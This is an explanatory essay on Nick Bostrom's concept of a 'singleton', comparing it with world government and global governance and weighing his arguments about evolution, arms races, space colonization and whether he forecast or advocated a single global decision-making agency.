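# Bostrom's singleton and world government: what the concept claims and whether it advocates global rule

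## What is a singleton, and how does it differ from a world government?

In discussions of humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first used the word this way in informal remarks in 2002. In 2005, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he wrote a short paper on the idea, which a philosophy journal published in 2006. Bostrom thought that a singleton might solve problems that a world of rival powers cannot, such as arms races, and that one would probably form eventually. Some readers have taken this as a call for world government. Whether they are right depends partly on the meaning of "singleton", which is not quite the same as that of "world government".

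### The definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", meaning that exactly one agency has no other agency above it.

Bostrom gave this agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

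A singleton must have both abilities but need not use them much. It could leave taxation to local councils for a thousand years and remain a singleton, provided it could take taxation back. A world parliament that any large province could successfully defy would not be a singleton, because it could not prevent threats. Nor would a world monarch whom nobody could ever depose but whose role was purely ceremonial, since the monarch would lack the necessary control.

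Whether something is a singleton also depends on the "domain" in question. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, if they were so far apart that none could affect another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach, because it would not control them and they might threaten it.

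Later explanations of the term are looser. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion post on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Both capture the general idea but omit the requirement in Bostrom's 2005 definition that a singleton be able to stop a breakaway power. If humanity acted coherently for twenty years through luck and good will, but had no means of stopping a breakaway power in the twenty-first, it would not meet that definition.

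### Bostrom's examples

A democratic world republic could be a singleton. Its citizens would disagree about a great deal, but they would form one agency because they would settle their disagreements through elections, a legislature, and courts whose rulings hold everywhere. Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals, and those agents or their elected representatives could decide what the whole should do.

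A world dictatorship gets its unity more simply, from the will of one ruler or ruling group, and it meets the definition as well as the republic does. An agency can hold the two powers regardless of how it acquired them or whose interests it serves.

Bostrom's third example is a friendly superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human being. It fits the phrase "one agency" most literally, since the machine is a single decision-maker. Bostrom specifies that it must be powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It might still govern very little. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and remain virtually undetectable in the daily life of the people under it. Bostrom uses this case to warn against picturing every singleton as a huge human bureaucracy that is rigid, inefficient and always expanding its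 own powers. He thinks some singletons would be like that and others might not. A similar example is what he calls a "transcending upload", a biological mind that achieves world domination after being transferred to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence.

The remaining two examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Bostrom counts the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as one "agency" in a broad sense, because all the deciders would decide alike on any fundamental question.

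The example of people who want the same things fits the definition least well. They may have no enemies among themselves, but that does not mean they could stop one, and Bostrom does not explain where the power to stop a future dissenter would come from. Perhaps everybody else would act against the dissenter. In that case the ability is real, but it is spread across the whole population and no institution holds it.

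A self-enforcing moral code could become universal if it includes a rule that followers give one another preferential treatment. While followers are few, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once there are enough of them, and they can monitor and enforce compliance, an outsider gets worse terms in most dealings than a follower would. Joining is then in the outsider's interest, even if the code itself holds no appeal.

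Bostrom also requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A universal and well-kept ban on lying would probably fall short, because people could obey it perfectly and still pursue conflicting goals. A code that meets this condition makes humanity one agency through the pressure its followers put on each other.

### World government, federalism and global governance

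The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. The idea is very old and has taken many forms. In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted a universal monarch because two equal rulers who quarrel need a judge with wider jurisdiction. In 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan, Albert Einstein wanted a world government that would operate under a constitution approved by the nations, settle their conflicts by judicial decision, and have sole control of offensive weapons.

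Richard Falk, a scholar of international relations who thinks humane global arrangements are possible without a world government, listed in 1995 what such a government would involve at minimum. All disputes would go to a third party for peaceful and compulsory settlement according to law. States and regions would disarm completely. There would be a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some form of centralized leadership.

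Falk's list describes institutions, whereas Bostrom's definition describes powers and leaves open what sort of thing holds them. Something can therefore fit either concept without fitting the other. The self-enforcing moral code is a singleton but not a government, because it has no legislature or leader. An Earth government could have every item on Falk's list and still not be a singleton if there were independent colonies on Mars.

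A world government is a singleton only if nothing outside or inside it can successfully challenge it. Bostrom is therefore a little loose when he writes that a world government is "only one type of singleton among many". Taken alone, the phrase implies that every world government is a singleton, which his own remark about space colonies rules out.

To be a singleton, a world government must be able to withstand threats from within as well as from outside. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. If he was right about the collapse, such a monarchy would be a world government too weak to be a singleton.

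World federalism is one design for a world government. Member states would keep authority over local and national matters, and a democratic federal government would handle what states cannot manage alone. The United World Federalists, an American organization founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into such a federation, with powers to control armaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most modern advocates of world government have wanted something similar. They have generally proposed gradual changes to global institutions rather than the wholesale dismantling of states.

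A world federation would be a singleton if the federal level could defeat any attempt to break away or overthrow it, and if it had effective control over the major features of the world. A confederation that its members were free to leave would not qualify. Nor would the "pacific federation" that Kant recommended for the world as he found it, because he specified that it should preserve the freedom of each member and not seek power like that of a state.

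Global governance, the loosest of these terms, covers the rules and institutions that coordinate states and other actors, with or without a supreme authority above them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who rejects a global parliament as infeasible and unwieldy, uses the term for collective organization and "regulation without coercion". She means networks of regulators, judges and legislators who work with their counterparts in other countries. Such networks may do a lot of good, but without coercion they cannot put down a determined challenger. Thomas Weiss regrets that attention has shifted from world government to global governance. He finds the existing voluntary arrangements "so obviously inadequate" that he asks whether the world can do without institutions that have some authority above the state.

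The United Nations is a form of global governance. UN Geneva's *The work of the UN* describes it as an organization where 193 countries come together to discuss and address shared challenges. The Security Council can make decisions that bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the organization can neither tax the world's population nor reassign territory. It also lacks most of what is on Falk's list. Bostrom calls the United Nations and its predecessor, the League of Nations, the most ambitious efforts so far to set up "limited forms of world government", but by his own definition neither comes close to being a singleton. The present world is multipolar, with several independent powers at the top and nothing above them.

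### Existential risk and existential security

Much of the case for a singleton concerns catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This would include a global tyranny that lasted forever, but not a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which Bostrom writes would be horrible but something humanity could eventually recover from. The philosopher Toby Ord draws much the same boundary in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, counting extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. He calls the condition to aim for "existential security". The forum post *What is existential security* explains that he means a state in which existential risk is low and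 stays low.

Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he considers an impossible target. What matters is the total over all of the future, and a small constant risk adds up. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving all the centuries to come would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905,

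or better than 90%. The post points out that a steady risk would also do if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, comes to a total of about 1%.

Ord expects that reaching existential security will take major changes to norms and institutions. But existential security is defined by how much danger humanity faces, not by who is in charge. A multipolar world could have it if its members managed their risks well enough, and a singleton could lack it. So the claim that humanity needs existential security does not by itself imply that humanity needs a singleton.

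### Is the concept too broad?

The term "singleton" could be criticized as too broad because it covers both a world tyranny and a morality that everyone shares. Most people would much rather live under the shared morality, so why put the two in the same category?

According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. By this he means problems in which independent parties end up with a result that is bad for them all because no one can bind the others. In an arms race, each state may have sensible reasons to arm, but all of them end up poorer and in more danger than if they could have made and relied on an agreement to stop. Bostrom also includes the undesirable directions in which evolution might take a population that nobody steers. He thinks that an intelligent species that can solve such problems may develop very differently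 over the long run from one that can't, and argues that this makes it useful to have one word for everything that provides the ability.

This is a reasonable defence, within limits. Political scientists call both Denmark and North Korea "states" because, for some purposes, it matters only that an effective authority governs the territory. "Singleton" is similarly useful for asking whether a civilization can steer itself, but not for asking whether anyone would want to live there. A singleton may also be unwilling to solve a problem that it could solve. For example, a world dictator with the power to end an arms race might prefer to use the weapons.

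A more serious difficulty is how broad the category is. Suppose independent states made treaties that solved every global coordination problem and that no state could profitably break. Someone who holds that only a singleton can solve these problems might reply that the treaties had turned the world into a singleton. The claim would then be true whatever happened, so it would no longer be a reason to prefer one kind of institution to another. Bostrom avoids this by writing only that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top, which leaves the matter open to evidence. Anyone who argues for a singleton on the grounds of coordination also has to keep to the 2005 definition, with its two powers, throughout the argument.

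The breadth of the term also creates a practical problem, because readers tend to replace the abstract concept with its most familiar example. The forum post *Singleton*, whose full title announces the risks and benefits of "one world governments", introduces "a single world government (a singleton)" as though the two terms were interchangeable. It argues that such a government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but that a stable tyrannical one would itself be an existential risk. These claims about a government may be correct, but they do not automatically apply to a singleton in the form of a shared moral code, which would have no police force for a tyrant to seize.

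### Four separate claims

Someone who writes favourably about singletons could be making any of four claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

The most modest claim about singletons is that the concept is useful for thinking about the future. Someone who dreads every possible singleton can agree with this and find the concept just as useful.

Whether a singleton will form is a separate question. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, and he thinks this is more likely true than not. In 2003 Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, made a stronger claim about the narrower case of a world state, which he called inevitable. A person can make either forecast and still welcome or fear the outcome.

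Bostrom explicitly claims that a singleton "of a good type" would have advantages. He includes the qualifier because he holds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. His claim gives a pro tanto reason in favour of such a singleton, meaning a reason that others can outweigh.

The claim that people should now work to create a singleton is the only one of the four that amounts to advocacy, and it needs much more support than the others. Its defender has to show that the people who tried would be likely to get a good singleton, that no less drastic arrangement would be enough, and that the attempt itself would not do more harm than the result would do good. Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised the last difficulty in 1756, in discussing the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a permanent federation of European states. He thought the plan perfectly rational, and believed that if the federation existed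 for a single day it would last forever. He also thought that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Although he granted all the federation's advantages, he would not say whether it was more to be desired or feared.

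## Why did Bostrom think a singleton might be needed, and is it the only way?

Bostrom made his most detailed case for a singleton in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he had circulated as a draft in 2001. He argued that ordinary competition, rather than war, might eventually eliminate everything that makes life worth living, and that if we are heading that way, only a singleton could prevent it.

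Bostrom was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that people can trust evolution to keep going in a good direction because biological and cultural evolution have produced consciousness, language and rising living standards. He thinks this record is weak evidence, because humans would see much the same history whether life's prospects were generally good or generally terrible. Suppose that life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before any creature could ask where it came from. Everyone able to ask would live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on an unbroken run of success. Even if progress was inevitable up to now, it might not continue.

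### Two bad futures

Bostrom described two ways life could become more complex and productive while losing its value. Both involve uploads, which are minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of a brain.

In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads learn to split minds into modules and trade them. An upload no longer needs to be good at arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module when it has accounts to do. Later it rents modules for language and even for running its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result may be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. This troubles Bostrom because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He would not mind if the beneficiaries were machines. He admits that this future may be impossible, since a mathematics module might work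 well only with a language module made to fit it, and the most efficient unit would then still be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to be confident of that.

In the second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive labour. People enjoy jokes, friendship and dancing because the tendencies behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, these tendencies could be a handicap.

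Some of this might survive as showing off. A peacock's tail is useless in itself, but only a healthy peacock can grow one, and much human extravagance may have a similar explanation. Bostrom doubts that display would save much. Uploads might reproduce without sex, which would remove an important reason to show off. If a trusted auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would take fewer resources than a display. Some displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

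Present-day life is a poor guide to this because human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. People have small families and children take years to grow up, so the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. Uploads, by contrast, could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers in days. An unchecked population grows exponentially, but even if uploads colonized space in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of the elapsed time. Incomes would fall until most uploads could not afford to make another copy and had little to spare for pleasure.

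### The argument in steps

Bostrom calls beings who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents". Their rivals devote all their resources to growing and multiplying.

1. Left to itself, evolution will lead to one of the bad futures or to something like them. Bostrom leaves this premise open. He writes that there is "no strong reason either for or against" it, so everything after it is conditional.

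2. If so, eudaemonic agents will lose ground, because whatever they spend on play their rivals spend on growth. They might run out of resources and die. They might instead survive, even in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom leaves open which of these would happen, though he doubts that they could protect their property forever. He counts both as disasters, since in either case the rivals use up resources that could have supported better lives.

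3. Nobody can reliably prevent the rivals from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random copying mistakes, but a mind can also change as it learns, acquires new abilities or combines with other minds. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experiment altogether, and Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and he can see no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

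4. A society can, however, change what competition rewards. Laws and institutions already help to determine which types prosper. A ban on outsourcing would be expensive, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get things done. Bostrom prefers to tax it and to subsidize eudaemonic minds. He would not try to eliminate all other kinds of agent, since many would be harmless or useful. Robots without feelings, for example, could own property and still make everyone else richer.

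5. A local power that adopts such a policy will fall behind. It gives up some productivity, so its less scrupulous neighbours outgrow it, and the competition that it suppressed among its own inhabitants reappears among the powers. In the end it becomes marginal or abandons the policy. It may even abandon the policy early, because it can see what is coming.

6. Only a power with no outside competitors can therefore keep the policy going. It must also prevent any group inside it from overthrowing its constitution. A world order that meets both conditions is a singleton.

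This argument is about what it would take to avoid a certain outcome. Bostrom adds that what people should promote now is a separate question.

### An example with numbers

A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how taxes could work and why they might fail locally. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 99% of the world's wealth and their rivals hold 1%. The eudaemonic agents spend part of their income on enjoying life, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. The rivals reinvest everything and grow by 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of eudaemonic wealth to rival wealth is

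99 × (1.02 ÷ 1.03)^*t*.

After a century, the eudaemonic agents still have about 97% of the wealth, but their share falls to half after about 470 years and to about 0.6% after 1,000 years.

Nobody in this example has become poorer, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth has grown about 400-million-fold over the 1,000 years. If a fixed stock of matter and energy eventually limits growth, their wealth will shrink along with their share. If it doesn't, the loss is that the other 99.4% of the wealth could have gone to something better. Bostrom regards that as a disaster, though someone who cares only whether eudaemonic agents survive comfortably may not.

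Suppose a government takes about 1% of the rivals' wealth each year. The rivals' growth falls to about 2%, the same as everyone else's, and the eudaemonic agents' share stops declining. A smaller levy would also help if the government gave the money to the eudaemonic agents. At 0.5% a year, their share would fall slowly and eventually settle at a little over half. The government can therefore use the rate to control how much eudaemonic life it protects.

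Suppose next that the 1% levy applies only in one jurisdiction, which has 99% of the world's wealth. The remaining 1% belongs to rivals in a second jurisdiction with no levy, where wealth grows by 3% a year. Inside the first jurisdiction the levy works as well as before. But the jurisdiction as a whole grows at only about 2% a year, so the second one catches up after about 475 years. After 1,000 years the first has about 0.6% of the world's wealth. Its share would fall faster if the rivals it taxes could move abroad.

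For centuries, the levying jurisdiction would be far richer than its neighbour and could try to impose the levy there too. If it succeeded completely and permanently, it would be well on the way to becoming a singleton. The result also depends on a lasting gap in growth rates. If the eudaemonic agents grew by 2.9% a year instead of 2%, parity would take about 4,700 years, and with no gap there would be no decline.

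### Arms races, space and decisive leads

Evolution is one of four problems Bostrom listed in 2005 as reasons to favour a good singleton. The others are arms races, a race to colonize space, and the possibility that one party gains an overwhelming technological lead.

Bostrom feared that an arms race with future weapons, perhaps based on nanotechnology, could cause human extinction. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses bargaining theory to explain why it is difficult for rivals to agree to stop. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later. The second country may therefore prefer to fight now. Companies avoid this problem because national courts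 enforce their contracts. Sovereign states have no such court above them, but a singleton could act as one.

Bostrom relied on work by the economist Robin Hanson for the colonization race. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson modelled space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A colony grows at one oasis and then launches "seeds" towards others. The first seed to reach an empty oasis gets it, because nobody enforces property rights there. Hanson also assumed that colonists have varied values and are free to act on them.

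Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and one in *A* survives the journey on average. Each colony then produces *N* ÷ *A* new ones. If this number were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could sacrifice a little growth for speed, for example by launching earlier. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would eventually become the new front. This stops only when *N* ÷ *A* falls to 1 and the front is moving as fast as it can sustain. By then, everyone still at the front behaves as though only speed mattered, whatever their ancestors wanted. A colony that stopped to build a lasting civilization would lose the oases ahead. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

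Bostrom writes that Hanson's model predicts this outcome "in the absence of a singleton". That is a reasonable gloss, although the model contains no government. The result comes from the colonists' independence and the lack of enforceable property rights. It also depends on how far the seeds travel. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, notes that short journeys give selection many generations in which to act, whereas colonization over long distances takes few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies.

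A singleton would also have to be in place early. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that a central authority could keep colonists in line while the region around Earth was still growing quickly, because it could send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who broke the rules. Once that growth slowed and enough varied colonists had got far enough away, it could no longer catch them. Hanson gave only "at least a 5% chance" that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants. Bostrom proposed that a singleton could solve the enforcement problem by delaying colonization until it knew how to give every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. This may be technically possible, but because it relies on delay, a singleton formed after the race to colonize had begun might be too late.

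The argument about a decisive lead is different, because a singleton may form in either case. A state, a small group or even an individual might gain such a large advantage in some technology that it could take whatever it wanted from everyone else. Assadi illustrates how this might happen with the industrial revolution, which took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration, starting from the 15% or so that China or the United States has now, might take one country to 95%. But several countries might speed up at about the same time, so that none gained a decisive lead.

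Bostrom observes that whoever obtained a decisive lead might use it to establish a singleton. He argues that people who set one up earlier, before anyone knew who would win, could have shared the benefits more equally. This is a reason to prefer one singleton to another, and it is much weaker for someone who thinks a decisive lead is unlikely. They could also try to prevent anyone from getting such a lead, which would not obviously require a singleton.

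### Does competition destroy what people value?

Competition has taken humanity in directions that nobody chose. Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition again leads somewhere almost no one would have chosen. The term does not imply that the result would be bad.

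Modern societies keep many customs that make them less competitive. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from selection may be temporary. First, people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, but population growth could eventually use up that surplus. Second, technology now changes too quickly for the practices best suited to one period to spread before the next begins, but they would spread if technology stagnated.

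Hanson mostly agrees with Bostrom about the power of selection. In a mailing-list message, Hanson (2003) wrote that without "unified control over the universe" nobody could take over evolution in the long run, which supports the claim that a singleton would be necessary. He is less sure that the alternative would be terrible. The colonists at his frontier live hard lives with few luxuries, but Hanson thinks they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness". If he is right, one of Bostrom's two bad futures may be less bad than it sounds. His point doesn't apply to the other, because beings without consciousness cannot be happy, and Hanson says it is hard to predict what kinds of minds the colonists would have.

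In a 2021 blog post, *On Evolved Values*, Hanson considered whether there could be a stable situation where the beings that reproduce most also happen to promote other values. He thought this might be possible but hard to maintain for long. The only alternative he saw was to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. He wrote that this would take a strong government over the whole civilization, would work only until that civilization met expansionist aliens, and would risk a slow "rot".

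Bostrom's best reply is that his singleton would not have to stop evolution. It would tax some types and subsidize others, and he thinks it could permit novelty and experiment because it could still intervene if something went wrong. This answers the charge that a singleton must be static, but it does not show that a singleton would stay competent, since no rival would exist to overtake it if it decayed. He has to concede the point about aliens, because by his own definition a civilization with independent aliens within reach is not a singleton.

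A more direct objection to the premise is that eudaemonic agents need not grow more slowly than their rivals. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman and credits Paul Christiano with elaborating it. Agents who care about the distant future can compete as hard as anyone now and put off enjoying themselves until their rivals can no longer take their resources. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with music has as much reason to reach it first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. In the numerical example, the eudaemonic agents would reinvest everything, grow by 3% a year, and keep their 99% share without any levy.

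Bostrom had considered a similar idea in 2004, that individuals might be left to decide for themselves when to invest and when to enjoy the proceeds. Governments do not generally think they must tax investment to make sure people consume enough. But he gave three reasons to doubt the idea.

One is theft, since property rights may not be secure. If the two groups rob each other, he expects the more productive one to gain on balance. Shulman and Christiano argue that the rivals need not be more productive, so this does little to answer them.

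Another is the free-rider problem. A million people might each want eudaemonic life to exist in the far future but realize that their own contribution would make almost no difference. They would all spend their money on something else, and eudaemonic life would disappear even though they all wanted to preserve it. This problem applies less to an agent who can secure a whole galaxy for its own purposes than to people who hope that others will keep such life going.

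His strongest reason is that values change. An agent might spend a million years competing ruthlessly for the sake of a future full of art and friendship, and by the end no longer care about either. Its descendants might never have cared. The eudaemonic population would then shrink unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction. But Bostrom also describes how advanced beings might prevent such changes. Copies could be almost perfectly reliable, and an upload could authorize a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to reverse any change to its mind that it would not have approved beforehand. If these methods work, patient eudaemonic agents could keep up with their competitors; otherwise, they would decline as in the numerical example, but because their values changed. Nobody knows whether these methods would work, so Bostrom was right to leave the premise open.

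### Is a singleton the only solution?

Suppose competition would eliminate what people value. Bostrom wrote in 2004 that controlling evolution "could only be accomplished by a singleton". A year later he was more cautious about coordination problems in general.

Assadi names three things that could each, in principle, prevent competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but have bad long-run effects. Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If a future without any of these must be an evolutionary one, then, leaving aside extinction, its probability is at least

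P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gave each of these absences a 50% chance would get a minimum of 12.5%. To get a minimum below 1%, with the same confidence at each stage, they would have to think each remedy nearly 80% likely to appear if the previous ones had not. Assadi does not argue for any particular figure, but uses the formula to show how confident a person has to be before dismissing the possibility.

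The political theorist Daniel Deudney describes a more general form of coordination among independent powers, mutual restraint, in which each power accepts limits on its actions and helps hold the others to theirs. He regards this as a third option besides anarchy, in which nothing limits the powers, and hierarchy, in which one of them rules the rest.

Arrangements of this kind exist on a small scale. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States have cooperated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

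Restraining evolution would be much harder. The fishers could see one another's boats, and they did not have to keep their system going for millions of years against rivals who gained a little from every violation. Better technology might make agreements easier to enforce. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But technology might also help states cheat. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose entrants had to write weapons-inspection software that looked honest but would accept fake warheads as real ones. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

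Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi thinks they might, partly because many political disagreements turn out to be about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more skeptical. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. Even complete convergence would not count against Bostrom, because one of his examples of a singleton is a world in which everyone shares the same basic values.

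He has a similar reply to those who favour coordination among separate powers. In 2004 Bostrom included "a stable alliance of leading powers" in his list of possible singletons. He discussed such coordination when considering a war over resources between eudaemonic agents and their rivals. He expected mixed coalitions to bargain for members, and thought technologies that could read minds and control motives might allow agents to commit themselves permanently to a coalition. Any eudaemonic agents on the winning side could then be safe forever. But the winning coalition would have no outside competitors and would enforce basic laws on its members, so it would itself be a singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

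This reply again risks making the claim true by definition, because Bostrom could call any group of powers that managed to control evolution a singleton.

The 2005 definition prevents this if applied strictly. A hundred states might all impose the levy from the numerical example and agree to punish any state that drops it. They would form a singleton if together they could also put down every other threat to their supremacy and control taxation and territory throughout the world. But if the agreement covered only the levy, each state would keep its own army and decide everything else for itself, including whether to go to war over a border. No single agency would control the major features of such a world, yet the levy would work.

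Assadi admits that the boundary between a world government and strong coordination is unclear, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). By Bostrom's definition, though, a worldwide confederation on the same model would not be a singleton, because like Congress in those years it could not levy taxes.

A narrow agreement of this kind might not last. War between its members could destroy it, and Bostrom could reasonably say that only a body with much wider powers could keep it in force for a very long time. But that is a prediction about institutions, and he would need evidence for it beyond the argument about evolution. That argument does support a weaker sentence in his conclusion: "Long-term control of evolution requires global coordination." The levy must apply everywhere that competitors might arise, but it does not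 follow that whoever maintains it must be supreme in everything else.

A strong defensive advantage is harder for Bostrom to count as a singleton, because it requires no coordination. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life without an agreement with the farmers who had displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere. Assadi suggests that space might one day offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that none can affect another. Long before then, invading across the distances between stars might take too many resources. A thousand independent civilizations that could not conquer one another would not be a singleton under any reasonable definition, and some of them could choose to be eudaemonic.

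Bostrom's best reply is that safety at home does not settle who gets the resources that nobody owns yet. In his 2008 version of the colonization race, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need. The race still happens because the colonists are competing for empty oases. A eudaemonic civilization could be perfectly secure around its own star while faster rivals took the rest of the galaxy. Without a singleton or some narrower agreement, it could prevent this only by joining the race and keeping its values intact until the end.

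## Did Bostrom predict a singleton rather than propose one?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is a forecast that a singleton will eventually form, whereas his arguments about evolution and arms races concern what one could do. In 2005 he called the hypothesis an open question, and his opinion that it is "more likely true than not" implies only a probability above 50%. He gave no exact figure or date. Either a worldwide tyranny or a democratic world federation would fulfil the forecast.

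Bostrom was at least as cautious a few years later. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he called a singleton "one possibility" and mentioned both problems it could overcome and risks it might increase.

### Bostrom's reasons

His first reason is a historical trend toward larger social organization. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have now added regional alliances and international organizations. Bostrom thinks extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. He cites *Nonzero* (1999) by the journalist Robert Wright, who argues that new technologies keep giving people more ways to gain from cooperation, and that societies grow larger as they use them.

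Technology might also make control easier. Bostrom lists better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and artificial intelligence. Cryptography could have the opposite effect, since people who can hide their messages and money are harder to govern. But he limits this point to singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption would do little to stop a singleton that consisted of values everyone shared.

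A catastrophe might create demand for a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up its formation, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. These examples support only part of his claim, because the wars persuaded states to build new institutions but not to give them power over the strongest states. He also expects that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if its disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

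Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if one is really needed. This part of his forecast comes closest to his view of a singleton's advantages, but it is still a claim about what people will come to want.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that one party might gain a decisive technological lead. That could happen quickly, whereas the historical trend has taken thousands of years.

### Does history lead to a single government?

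The anthropologist Robert Carneiro tried to quantify the trend. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he wrote that for about two million years people lived in bands or villages that were, as far as anyone can tell, completely independent. Villages began to combine around 5000 BC, and the first state formed around 4000 BC. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, then fell as larger units absorbed villages faster than new villages formed. By 2005 there were 193 units, and he thought the trend would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

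In 1978 Carneiro estimated that there were 600,000 political units in 1000 BC. The figure is very rough because nobody counted villages at the time, but even if the true number was a tenth of that, the decline since then has been enormous.

Carneiro argued that the first states arose from war between people who had nowhere to flee. He had done fieldwork among the Kuikuru, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people in Brazil. Their farming was more productive than that of the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million, so productive farming alone could not explain why states arise. Villages fought both in the Amazon and on the coast of Peru. In the Amazon, the losers could clear another patch of forest and start again. The fertile valleys of coastal Peru were enclosed by desert, mountains and sea, so once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit to the winners.

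The Earth is like one of these valleys because the losers of a world war could not leave. If people could set up independent colonies in space, the situation would be more like the Amazon.

The trend is slow. If the number of units had fallen by the same percentage every year from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005, it would have halved about every 310 years. At that rate, more than 120 states would remain in 2205, and the number would not reach one until about AD 4350. Carneiro's 1978 estimate gives a date of around AD 4000. When an interviewer asked Carneiro how long a world state would take, he said hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

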